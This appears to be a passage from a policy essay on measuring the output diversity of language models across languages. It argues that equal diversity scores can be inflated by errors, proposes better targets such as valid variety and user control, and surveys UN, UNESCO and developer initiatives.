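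Finding rare errors requires sampling many answers. If 1% of a model's Hindi answers contain a dangerous dose, a sample of 15 has only a 14% chance of including one, while a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), translation software has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The panel also reports that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. More varied answers would not help these users, who need the one right answer.

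### Advice for a wedding guest

Now suppose the same two people ask what to wear to a colleague's wedding and what to give. A model might assume an American reception when asked in English and a Hindu ceremony when asked in Hindi. Both are guesses, since the English request may come from Delhi, and the Hindi speaker may be going to a Muslim wedding in Lucknow or a civil one in London.

A fair system would ask where the wedding is and what kind it is, or offer a few options and say which kind of wedding each suits. It should do this equally well in both languages. If it always suggests the same red sari or toaster, it is also too uniform within a language, since many outfits and gifts would be suitable.

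If the user adds that it is a Sikh wedding in Amritsar, the English and Hindi answers should agree on the essentials, such as covering one's head in the gurdwara (the Sikh place of worship). Answers in the two languages should therefore become more similar as the request becomes more specific. Researchers could test this by sending vague and detailed versions of the same request in both languages. If the answers still disagree about the essentials after the user has named the ceremony and the city, the model is giving at least one of the two users a poor answer.

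If they ask for a wedding toast instead, the two texts need not match. A good Hindi toast may depend on a rhyme or a film song that has no English equivalent, and different guests should get different toasts.

### Why equal diversity scores are a poor target

A regulator might ask for the same output diversity in every language. This sounds fair, but errors can raise the score, as in the example of the Basque answers about Spanish rivers. If a share e of a model's answers are errors, the effective number of answers (D) breaks down into three parts:

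D(all) = exp(h) × D(valid)^(1 − e) × D(errors)^e, where h = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

Suppose a model asked for wedding advice in English gives six equally common good suggestions and no errors, so its effective number is 6. In Hindi it gives only three equally common good suggestions, and 20% of its answers are errors spread evenly over eight kinds. Its effective number in Hindi is 1.65 × 2.41 × 1.52, or about 6.0. The regulator would see the two languages as equal, although Hindi users get half as many good suggestions and one bad answer in five.

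The risk is realistic because Davey and colleagues found that models less competent in a language tend to give more varied answers in it. A developer could also meet the target by raising the temperature in Hindi, which adds errors, or by making English answers more uniform, which doesn't help users of either language.

Equal variety scores could be wrong even without errors. One country may have many customs for naming a child, and another only a few. Accurate answers about the two countries would then differ in variety, and making them equally varied would misrepresent one of the countries.

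### Better targets

Three other targets come closer to what people want, though a poor system could pass each of them too.

| Target | What to measure | How a poor system could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Valid variety | The effective number of answers that competent local judges accept | All the accepted answers reflect one city or social class |
| Match to local people | The gap between each answer's share in the model's output and among people | It copies common prejudices, or gives the right mix to the wrong people |
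| User control | How far and how accurately answers change when the user asks | It works only for people who know what to ask for, or only in English |

Valid variety counts only valid answers, so errors don't raise the score. It suits open requests such as gifts, names and stories, but it depends on judges who know both the language and the place. A panel of Hindi speakers from Delhi might reject a valid answer that reflects a custom from rural Bihar.

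Comparing a model's answers with what local people write is the best check on stock portrayals, because it shows, for example, whether windmills appear more often in the answers than in what Dutch people write about themselves. But matching how often local people give each answer is a poor rule for advice. If 70% of guests in a town give cash, 20% household goods and 10% jewellery, a model that matched them exactly would recommend jewellery to one guest in ten, regardless of what that guest could afford. On medical questions, matching would reproduce common misconceptions.

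Rios-Sialer argues for control on the grounds that diversity has no meaning until someone says which differences count, and that the people affected should have a say in this. A guest, for example, may care about cost and religion but not about tone. But people cannot ask for a custom they have never heard of. Control can also be unequal across languages, since Zhao and colleagues found that naming a country usually changed answers most in English. Developers should therefore check that an instruction such as "suggest something less traditional" works as well in Hindi as in English.

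For high-stakes facts, a limit on harmful errors in each language should come before any of these targets. For open requests, valid variety is the most useful minimum, and user control can then guide the choice among valid answers. None of the three targets measures shared narrowing, because that requires comparing answers from different companies' models.

### What official bodies and developers have done

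Official demands have mostly concerned which languages technology supports. UN Geneva (2025) reports that the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted at a summit in September 2024, recognises cultural and linguistic diversity. At the summit, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company was working towards supporting 1,000 of the world's most spoken languages. A company could reach that goal with a model that gives the same few answers in every language, such as the same five suggestions for a wedding gift.

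The consultation draft of UNESCO's *Global Roadmap for Multilingualism in the Digital Era* (2025) calls on governments to require linguistic impact assessments when they regulate technology, and to let language communities control their own data. It also calls for better methods of evaluating the accuracy, quality and inclusivity of language technology, and for companies to make products that "pose no threat to linguistic or cultural integrity". The draft sets no target for how varied language models' answers should be, but an impact assessment could include one.

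UNESCO also convened an expert group on AI and culture, which published its report in September 2025. According to NEMO's *Expert report explores how AI is transforming culture*, the group recommends ways to make AI support cultural diversity instead of undermining it.

In July 2026, the United Nations panel named "knowledge and cultural homogenization" as a risk of concentrating AI development in a few hands. It estimates that over 1,000 languages already have the social and digital basis for proper inclusion in AI systems, and says that inclusion will take targeted investment, public datasets and benchmarks. The panel's mandate is to assess evidence, not to prescribe policy. It describes the evidence on AI's cultural effects as still emerging. Its first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

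Developers have begun to publish related measurements. OpenAI's IndQA benchmark, which Jain and Chopra cite, tests knowledge of Indian culture with questions in Indian languages. Anthropic's study of Claude's values examines differences between languages. Neither measures how many distinct good answers a Hindi speaker can get to the same request.

Hodel and West make the most direct proposal on shared narrowing. They want developers to disclose more about their training data and aims, and someone to monitor how similar models are to one another, as an early warning. They also want governments to subsidise models that serve minority communities and learn from less common text. Their precedent is banking, where the United States has policies to preserve minority-owned banks and exempts credit unions from federal income tax.
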